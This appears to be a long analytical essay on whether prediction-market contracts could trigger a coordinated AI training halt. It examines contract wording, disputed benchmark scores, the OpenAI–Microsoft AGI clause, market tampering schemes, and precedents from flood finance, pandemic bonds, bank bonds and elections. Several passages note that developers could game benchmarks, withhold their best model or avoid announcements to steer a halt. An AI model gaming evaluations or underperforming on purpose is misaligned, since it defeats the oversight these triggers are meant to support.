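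Kalshi's rules for the contract on whether any company achieves AGI are the strictest of the three. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces them, including a list of phrases that don't count, such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI". "AGI era" isn't on the list, but it fails the main test because it doesn't state that a company has achieved anything. The rules are much looser about whose announcement counts. A company qualifies if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its funding, valuation or profile. A start-up seeking publicity could therefore settle the contract with a press release. The undated Solflare page showed a 64% chance of a qualifying announcement before 2029, which can't be read as a 64% chance of AGI.

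It is unclear how far the Polymarket contract's price moved after the briefing, or whether anyone proposed or challenged a ruling. In the spring the price was still within the 11% to 15% range that The Information had reported. It was 14 cents on 18 May 2026, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). It was 12 cents on 3 June and about 12 to 13 cents in the trades that Struct listed a week later.

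Doubts about whether the remarks counted under the rules could have more than doubled the contract's price, even if nobody had changed their mind about Astra. As a rough example, suppose traders saw a 12% chance of an unmistakable announcement later in the year, which would make the contract worth about 12 cents. If they also saw a 20% chance that token holders would accept the remarks as an announcement, the contract would be worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 30 cents.

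Three days after the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Huang's post drew supporters and detractors. Huang doesn't represent OpenAI and didn't claim that Nvidia had built AGI, so his words met none of the three rules. They could still have contributed to a "consensus of credible reporting", even though Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train the model. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) refers to what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that the contract was still open on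 7 September.

Sites that rate contracts automatically had disagreed about the risk of a dispute. In May, Orrery rated the Polymarket contract's risk as low and found no obvious warning signs in its data. In June, ClearMarket gave the contract a C because it had several sources and no rule for settling conflicts between them. ClearMarket's assessment was more accurate, and developers who let software vet their contract could have missed the problem.

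Contracts on product releases can use a clearer test than anyone has for the creation of AGI. For GPT-6, Polymarket required that the model be open to the general public and stated that "a closed beta or any form of private access will not suffice", according to Struct. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised ChatGPT subscribers access in the following days. Under this rule, the limited release didn't count and access for subscribers probably did, so traders had little to argue about.

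Another problem with using announcements to trigger a halt is that companies decide whether to make them. If announcing "we have achieved AGI" meant 90 days without large training runs, OpenAI's lawyers would make sure that nobody said it, though executives could still speak of an AGI era. A company that had fallen behind might instead announce AGI early to stop everyone else.

### One model, two scores

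A milestone defined by a test score can still be disputed, even when an outside body measures the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on as it works. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test.

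Suppose developers had written this milestone contract in the summer:

*The contract pays $1 if, by 31 December 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that an AI model has scored at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3.*

The ruling could be "yes", because the Foundation reported 99.9%, Astra is an AI model, and the contract doesn't mention a harness. It could also be "no", because the Foundation's like-for-like score was 62.7%, and the higher figure is for Astra combined with extra software. Both readings are reasonable, and a developer would be tempted to support whichever one suited its position in the race.

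A tighter contract would name the standard harness, the set of puzzles and the version of each, and Astra's result would then clearly be a "no". But companies run their models with whatever software makes them most useful, so the 99.9% may better reflect what Astra can do in practice, and a contract that settles without dispute can still measure the wrong thing. If the purpose of a halt is to limit danger, developers should probably count the best score that any publicly documented set-up achieves within a cap on computing.

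Other measures have changed after people began to rely on them. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of research-level mathematics problems, after finding errors affecting 42% of them. The hardest tier went from 50 problems at launch to 43. A contract that required a score of 90% on that tier would have needed 45 correct answers on the old set and 39 on the new one. If six of the original 50 official answers had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 88% and missed the threshold.

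In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software bugs. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that had memorised the expected answers could therefore score higher than one that worked out its own correct solutions.

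As models improve, they solve the valid test problems, so flawed ones make up more of those left unsolved. A test is therefore least reliable near the top of its scale, which is where a contract on an alarming level of ability would set its threshold. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, has no such ceiling, but it still depends on how the evaluator counts. METR published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not regard the figures as robust. A contract that pays if "METR reports a time horizon of at least" a certain number of hours could have been settled using any of the three.

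### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a trigger tied to AGI for almost seven years. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had created it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it did not specify how to measure this.

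OpenAI's board was to decide whether the company had reached AGI, and OpenAI stood to gain from a "yes", which would have denied Microsoft any later technology. In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June, before the court ruled.

By then the companies had added a second definition. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it measures something different. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre system that everyone uses, or build a dangerous one before selling anything.

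In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced what depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models created after AGI. If the panel confirmed the claim, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would end, and so would Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

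Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned the arrangement six months later. Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, reported its end on 27 April, and no ruling by the panel had become public. The companies now relied on fixed dates and a cap on payments. When Brockman spoke of an AGI era in September, his words therefore had no effect on Microsoft's rights, though they might have started a legal fight a year earlier.

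This history is discouraging for a joint halt. OpenAI and Microsoft had a close commercial relationship, expensive lawyers and strong reasons to avoid a public quarrel, yet they tried a board decision, a profit target and an expert panel, then dropped the milestone. Three rival developers would trust each other less and possibly have more at stake. They also couldn't replace the milestone with a date, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, because those companies only needed to know when payments would stop, while developers who want to halt when AI becomes dangerous can't set that date in advance.

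### Clarifications and tampering

Exchanges often have to interpret a rule after trading has begun. When US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket decided that the raid did not count as an invasion, because its contract required an offensive intended to establish control over territory. Traders who had bet on an invasion pointed out that President Trump was talking about running the country. A month later, at least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC about how the exchange had handled a market on whether the rapper Cardi B performed at the Super Bowl, where she was part of another singer's show. Fortune (2026) reported that some Polymarket users were angry about Polymarket's result too.

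These disputes are rare compared with the thousands of contracts that settle each month, and Astral Codex Ten's impression in January 2026 was that the exchanges had handled them as well as possible. That may be fair to exchanges in general, but most contracts concern things like match results, which almost never cause trouble, so the low overall rate of disputes is not very reassuring about a contract on an AI milestone.

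Traders can also tamper with the source that the ruling relies on. In November 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled by a map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Shortly before the deadline, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance there, which may have been enough to decide the contract. The Institute removed the change and called it unauthorised, but did not say whether it was connected to betting.

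Polymarket also offers contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. Suppose that, with seconds to go, bitcoin is slightly below its starting price and "up" trades at 20 cents. A trader buys 50,000 contracts for $10,000, then buys enough bitcoin to push its price above the starting level. Her contracts pay $50,000, so even if she loses $4,000 when she sells the bitcoin, she makes $36,000. The scheme works because the ruling depends on the price at a single moment. If it depended on an hourly average, she would have to hold the price up for much longer.

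An AI developer has even more control over its own test scores. It could bring about a "yes" by training a model on problems similar to those in the test, or prevent one by withholding its best model.

### Writing a question that settles cleanly

Using several sources makes tampering harder, but only if the rules specify how to combine them. Suppose two evaluators each have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a milestone and a 10% chance of wrongly denying one, and their errors are independent. If both must confirm the milestone, the chance of a false "yes" falls to 1%, but the chance of missing a real one rises to 19%. If one confirmation is enough, the two figures swap. Developers who fear an accident more than a pointless halt should prefer the second rule, although a rival that wanted to force a halt would then need to mislead only one evaluator.

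Named judges could decide cases that nobody foresaw. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. A vague rule removes most of this benefit because it is likely to confuse all three in the same way. The developers could test for this before the contract opens by giving the judges a dozen imaginary cases, such as a president who "personally believes" his company has reached AGI, or a model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. If the judges disagreed, the developers could rewrite the rule before anyone knew whom the change would favour. If they agreed, the exchange could publish their answers for traders. The judges should receive a fixed fee, hold no shares in AI companies and be barred from trading the contract.

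If the contract specifies one version of a test, the test's owner can't move the threshold by correcting a few problems. But that version's errors remain, and an old version may leak into the data on which companies train their models. The contract could instead name a test whose problems stay secret, which a named evaluator would run once on a stated date. If the evaluator finds serious faults in the test, a refund is safer than a 50-50 split, since traders who expect a split will push the price towards 50 cents. However, a refund would leave the developers without a signal until they agreed on another test.

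A longer settlement window has smaller drawbacks. If the exchange waited 90 days after the deadline before ruling, evaluators would have time to find mistakes and outsiders could check disputed claims. At an interest rate of 4%, the delay would lower the value of a certain $1 payout by about one cent, and the price of a contract with an even chance of paying $1 by about half a cent. It would not delay the halt, because the developers act on the price while the contract is still trading. A longer window helps less with disputes over the meaning of a word, since 90 more days would not have settled whether Zelensky's jacket counted as a suit.

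## What happened when forecasts and prices were used to act

A clearly worded contract works as a trigger only if people act when it reaches its threshold. No AI developer has committed to acting on such a contract, so the evidence has to come from floods, epidemics, banks and elections, where people have acted on public numbers or planned to.

### Cash before a flood

In the summer of 2020 the United Nations tested a forecast trigger on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan that aid agencies endorsed that June, set two thresholds at one gauging station:

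- Agencies would get ready if forecasters, looking ten days ahead, saw more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second, which it does about once in five years.
- They would send cash if a five-day forecast put the water more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

Before the first warning of Bangladesh's 2020 flood season, the UN's emergency fund set aside $5.34 million and approved the letters releasing it. On 4 July a ten-day forecast crossed the threshold for preparing, and on 11 July the five-day forecast crossed the threshold for releasing cash. A UN spokesman said the money was available within four hours of a warning, according to South Asia Monitor's *UN releases Bangladesh flood aid in record time* (2020). The first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the flood was forecast to peak at the monitoring station. In the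 2019 flood, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared households that the World Food Programme selected for cash payments with similar households on the same lists that it left out. Each payment was 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food.

| Outcome | Selected for cash | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Took some action to prepare for the flood | 59% | 53% |
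| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey, about three months later | 84% | 80% |
| Life satisfaction out of 10, about three months later | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| An adult went a full day without food during the flood, as recalled five months later | 11% | 29% |

The agency paid only households with an active account at one mobile-money company, so recipients were not chosen at random. The households it left out had slightly less education and may have differed in other ways. The study also compared cash with no cash, so it can't show that cash before a flood does more good than the same cash soon afterwards. Recipients prepared more, which suggests that the timing helped, but the apparent benefit of each extra day's notice was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

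The scheme also reached fewer people than planned. The World Food Programme had planned to pay 55,500 households itself but paid 23,434. Counting all forms of aid, agencies reached 321,715 of an intended 390,000 people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

Still, the trigger itself worked, and the setting made that easier. Forecasters didn't have to allow for people's responses to the forecast, because moving a family's goats to higher ground doesn't change the level of the river. Payment depended on a single forecast, from Bangladesh's national flood centre, although a warning from either that centre or a global system could start the preparations. The money was already available. Pople and colleagues also credit decades of investment in measuring these rivers, which made the forecasts unusually accurate.

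False alarms also wasted few resources. When the planners checked past data, 40% of episodes had a readiness signal followed by a cash signal, 30% had only the readiness signal, and the other 30% had a cash signal without the ten-day warning. So three in seven readiness signals would have used some phone calls and staff time without leading to a payment. Even a payment for a flood that never came would have gone to very poor households. Three AI developers that halted on a false alarm would get much less in return, but they could copy the two steps. At a market price of 30 cents, they might list the training runs that a halt would cover and let inspectors in, and at 50 cents they would stop those runs.

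### Pandemic bonds that paid late

The World Bank's pandemic bonds used published conditions instead of a forecast to trigger payments. Investors bought the bonds in 2017, and some or all of their money would go to the poorest countries if an outbreak met the conditions for size, spread and growth. The class of bonds with looser conditions paid 11.5% interest, which Germany, Japan and Australia helped to fund, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

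The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. Covid-19 did meet the conditions for a payout, but slowly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The outbreak in China becomes public |
| 31 March 2020 | The outbreak meets all the conditions, by the World Bank's later account |
| 9 April | The final condition is still unmet, by the World Bank's account at the time |
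| 16–17 April | An independent company, AIR Worldwide, rules that the outbreak has met the conditions |
| 27 April | A steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached those countries |

The March date reported in Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* seems to conflict with Insurance Insider ILS's *World Bank confirms pandemic bond remains untriggered by Covid-19 pandemic*, but the case counts help explain the discrepancy. According to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020), the poorest countries had 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the conditions. That implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, which was the total at the end of March. So AIR Worldwide probably ruled in mid-April on data more than two weeks old. By 24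 April, the same countries had 35,195 cases, over seven times as many.

The terms caused much of the delay. The conditions had to hold for at least 12 weeks after the official start of the outbreak, so if that start was 31 December, no payment would have been possible before 24 March. The last condition to be met was exponential growth in cases in poor countries, according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*. This meant the money could be released only once the disaster it was supposed to prevent was under way. The condition also had a version of the feedback problem, because countries that slowed the virus by acting early made the payout less likely.

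The payout was the largest the terms allowed for a coronavirus. Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, reported that investors in the riskier class lost their whole investment, while those in the safer class lost 16.67%. Divided equally, the payout would have been about $3 million per country.

GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the complexity of the bond's conditions and points out that similar bonds have worked for earthquakes in Peru and Mexico. Investors in earthquake bonds also lose money in a disaster, but they can't dispute a seismograph reading, and relief efforts don't change the size of the earthquake.

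Like the bondholders, AI developers would lose money if the trigger were met, so they would have reason to ask for long averaging periods, several confirming sources and a high threshold. Each request might sound like sensible protection against a false alarm, but together they could delay a halt until it no longer mattered. The bondholders were paid 11.5% a year, whereas nobody is offering developers a similar return for accepting terms that make a halt easier to trigger.

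The World Bank had also set up a separate cash fund that a committee could spend on outbreaks that didn't meet the conditions. Developers could add something similar, such as a panel that could call for a shorter halt when the price was below 50 cents. The panel would bring back the negotiation that a fixed trigger is meant to avoid, but only in cases the rule had missed.

### Bank bonds and the regulator's judgement

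Banks could have used market prices as triggers for converting bonds into shares, but they mostly used accounting ratios instead. Lloyds issued the first large batch of these convertible bonds in 2009, and they were to become shares if the bank's core capital fell below 5% of its risk-weighted assets. Later international rules kept accounting ratios of this kind and also let a regulator convert the bonds or write them off if it judged that the bank was no longer viable.

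A share-price trigger would have exposed banks to the problems that the theory of price triggers predicts. Bondholders who stood to receive cheap shares could also have sold the stock short to force a conversion. An accounting ratio is harder for outsiders to manipulate, and a bank's managers can see it falling toward the trigger and raise capital in time. Regulators also wanted to decide for themselves when to step in.

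Accounting ratios can look healthy until a bank fails. Five large American institutions, including Lehman Brothers, collapsed or needed a rescue merger in 2008. Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott pointed out in 2009 that the last capital ratios these institutions reported were between 12.3% and 16.1%, when the legal minimum was 8%. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued in 2011 for triggers based on market values, which had given earlier warning, but regulators did not adopt them.

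The same thing happened at Credit Suisse. At the end of 2022 its main capital ratio was 14.1%, about twice the level that would have triggered an automatic write-down of its bonds. Its share price had been falling for two years, and customers were withdrawing deposits. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss regulator ordered the bank to write off about $17 billion of bonds as part of its sale to UBS. The regulator relied on a clause about government support because the ratio was far above the trigger. Bondholders sued, partly because shareholders, who would normally lose their money first, received about 3 billion Swiss francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal.

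The regulator's discretion let it act over a weekend, but also led to years of litigation over whether it had been entitled to do so. A trigger based on Credit Suisse's share price would probably have gone off much earlier. That might have prompted the bank to raise capital while investors were still willing to provide it, or it might have started the run on deposits sooner. Nobody can tell which, because the large banks never tried such a trigger.

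AI developers face a similar choice between relying on a market price and relying on their own safety tests, which resemble the capital ratio. But the bank regulator could impose its decision on everyone involved, while no authority has that power over AI developers spread across several countries.

### An alarm with no plan behind it

The nearest thing to a public trigger in AI was *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong in April 2022. It addressed the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to do as much good as possible through donations and careers, and which funds much AI safety work. Its author estimated a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years.

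The post's evidence was a single week of research, including Google's language model PaLM and work on using language models to direct robots. The original list, as quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), also included OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The post's author argued that the pieces of a system able to make long-term plans now existed separately, and that a few years of work might join them. The author proposed a campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power.

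The most damaging of the many replies to the post questioned what the alarm would achieve. One person who knew some of the movement's leaders offered to advocate for a workable strategy, but noted that the post had no plan. Another expected a successful alarm to produce hasty, badly aimed laws. The author had asked who would pull the alarm in practice and suggested Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder. A reader answered that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his wife was president of Anthropic.

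On 10 April the author withdrew the call, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and unlikely to lead to a coordinated effort, but kept the estimate of how soon AI might reach roughly human level. The retraction came within days, before anyone could have learned whether the forecast was right.

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) called the claim that AI would be extremely dangerous by 2029 strongly overstated and offered to bet money against it. Two people took the other side. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year. The bet was about the pace of AI progress, so its outcome doesn't settle whether AI will be extremely dangerous by 2029.

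A forecast aggregate would not have helped the author's case at the time. In the comments on the fire-alarm post, one reader said that the Metaculus forecasts had hardly moved. The author replied that an average of experts might take months to catch up. This was a fair point, since the median Metaculus date for general AI became more than 25 years earlier between early 2022 and early 2023. One alert reader can update much faster than an aggregate, but readers who disagree have no reason to treat that person's estimate as a signal to act.

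The post also lacked most parts of a working trigger. It gave a probability, but nobody had agreed on a threshold or a source, and no organisation had promised to act. A reader who welcomed the retraction suggested setting several alert levels in advance, which is close to what the flood planners in Bangladesh did.

### The market on Biden's withdrawal

Public odds might also lead people to coordinate without any agreement. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines this using the 2024 US presidential election. Before President Biden's debate with Donald Trump on 27 June, Polymarket gave about a 19% chance that Biden would leave the race. The figure reached 33% during the debate and roughly 50% by the next day. Donors, party leaders and journalists could all see that number and knew that others could too. Biden withdrew on 21 July.

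Nechepurenko's condition for a price to affect events can be written as:

|∂O/∂p| × σ(p) > δ

Suppose each 10-point rise in the prediction-market odds of Biden's withdrawal raised the true chance by 1 point. A 30-point rise would then have added 3 points. But nobody has measured this effect, and Nechepurenko acknowledges that its size is unknown. The party leaders who saw the odds had also watched the debate, read the polls and talked to donors.

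The formula also fits a formal trigger poorly, because it describes people who react to changes in a price, while parties to an agreement react to its level. If a price stays at 51 cents for a month, σ(p) is close to zero and the formula predicts no effect, but developers who had pledged to halt at 50 cents would have done so.

Nechepurenko uses an index to judge which price moves people will take seriously. It multiplies how well a move holds, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely the trading is spread among traders. He applies it to the contract on a Trump victory.

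| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | +11 points | +2 points | 0.15 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | +11 points | +11 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −4 points | −2 points | 0.22 |

These index values are rough. Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated the trading was, so he assumed a moderate level for all three events, and he relied on other researchers' descriptions to judge how one-sided it was. The table also leaves out his main example, the contract on Biden's withdrawal. The debate scores lowest because the jump in Trump's odds mostly faded, but the odds of Biden withdrawing rose that night and were higher still the next day.

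A manipulator could also score well on this index. If she does nearly all the buying through one account, the concentration term brings her score close to zero, but spreading the same purchases equally over ten accounts raises that term to 0.9. If purchases then make up 95% of the trading and the price drifts slightly upwards, her score would be about 0.89, higher than for any of the three real events. Nechepurenko does note that one-sided trading can be a sign of manipulation in a thin market.

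His most useful claim for AI is that people pay most attention to a market when it is least reliable. He finds that Polymarket had the most influence from June to August 2024, when a trade of a given size moved the price much more than it did near the election. But he measures influence by media mentions, which may have risen because the debate, the shooting and the withdrawal all happened in those months. Even so, the same thing could easily happen with AI. A surprising model release would send reporters to whatever AGI contract existed, and the one available in June 2026 had $78,000 of trades.

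Exchanges showed different prices in 2024, so people watching different exchanges did not see the same number. Nechepurenko expects this to weaken coordination. Developers could avoid the problem by naming their source, but donors and party leaders had no way to do that.

### Experiments on published odds

Research on voting offers better evidence of cause and effect, and it suggests that forecasts change behaviour, though not always in the leader's favour. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed people election forecasts. Seeing a candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected vote share made participants more certain of the result. In a game where voting cost money, higher odds of victory made them less likely to vote.

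Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had already revealed the likely result, until a reform moved their vote earlier. Rebecca Morton and three co-authors compared turnout before and after the change and estimated in 2015 that knowing the exit polls had cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. They also found that those who did vote were more likely to back the expected winner when they knew the exit polls.

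Neither study tested prediction markets, and exit polls probably carry more authority than a market price because they ask people how they have just voted. Nechepurenko cites earlier work by David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra that found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated.

A voter who learns that her side is almost certain to win can stay at home, because other people's votes will be enough. In the example of three developers, by contrast, a signal that makes each developer more confident that the others will halt should encourage it to halt too. The voting studies therefore show that published odds can change behaviour, but not whether a price of 50 cents would lead rival companies to halt together. An experiment could test this by giving groups of three players the payoffs from that example, then showing the same forecast publicly to some groups and privately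 to others.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on four features that should make a trigger easier to use, with the developers' 50-cent rule added for reference.

| Case | Could the response change the event? | Source of the signal | Commitment in advance | Who might resist or interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh floods | No | One forecast for the payments | Money set aside | Nobody obvious |
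| Pandemic bonds | Partly, by slowing the virus | One company applying published tests | Investors' money already held | Investors, when the terms were set |
| Credit Suisse bonds | Yes, by supporting the bank | A capital ratio and a regulator's judgement | Bond contracts | Bondholders, in court |
| Fire-alarm post | Yes, by slowing AI | One person's reading of the research | None | Readers who disagreed |
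| Biden's withdrawal | Yes, through donors and party leaders | Several exchanges | None | Supporters of either side |
| 50-cent AI trigger | Yes, by delaying the milestone | One named contract | Public pledges | Developers, investors and governments |

Only the flood scheme had all four features, and it was the clearest success. That fits the theory, but five very different cases can't show how much each feature contributed. The flood scheme also had accurate forecasts, and its false alarms did little harm. These advantages may have mattered just as much.

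The pandemic bonds had money in hand and an independent company to apply the rules, but they still paid late, so commitment is not enough if the parties commit to the wrong conditions. The earthquake bonds worked even though their investors stood to lose money. Opponents seem to do the most harm when they can influence the number or the wording used in the trigger, and AI developers could influence both.

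The developers would get two of the four features by naming one contract and signing pledges. The other two are harder to arrange, because a halt is meant to delay the milestone, and the companies that would have to halt are among those with the most to gain from moving the price.

The Sentinel essay proposes that a funder release money when the forecast of a major AI-enabled cyberattack crosses a threshold. This is much closer to the flood scheme. The funder can set the money aside beforehand, and better computer security is worth having even if the attack never comes. Unlike cash for flood victims, though, the money might prevent the event, so forecasters would still have to allow for the funder's response.
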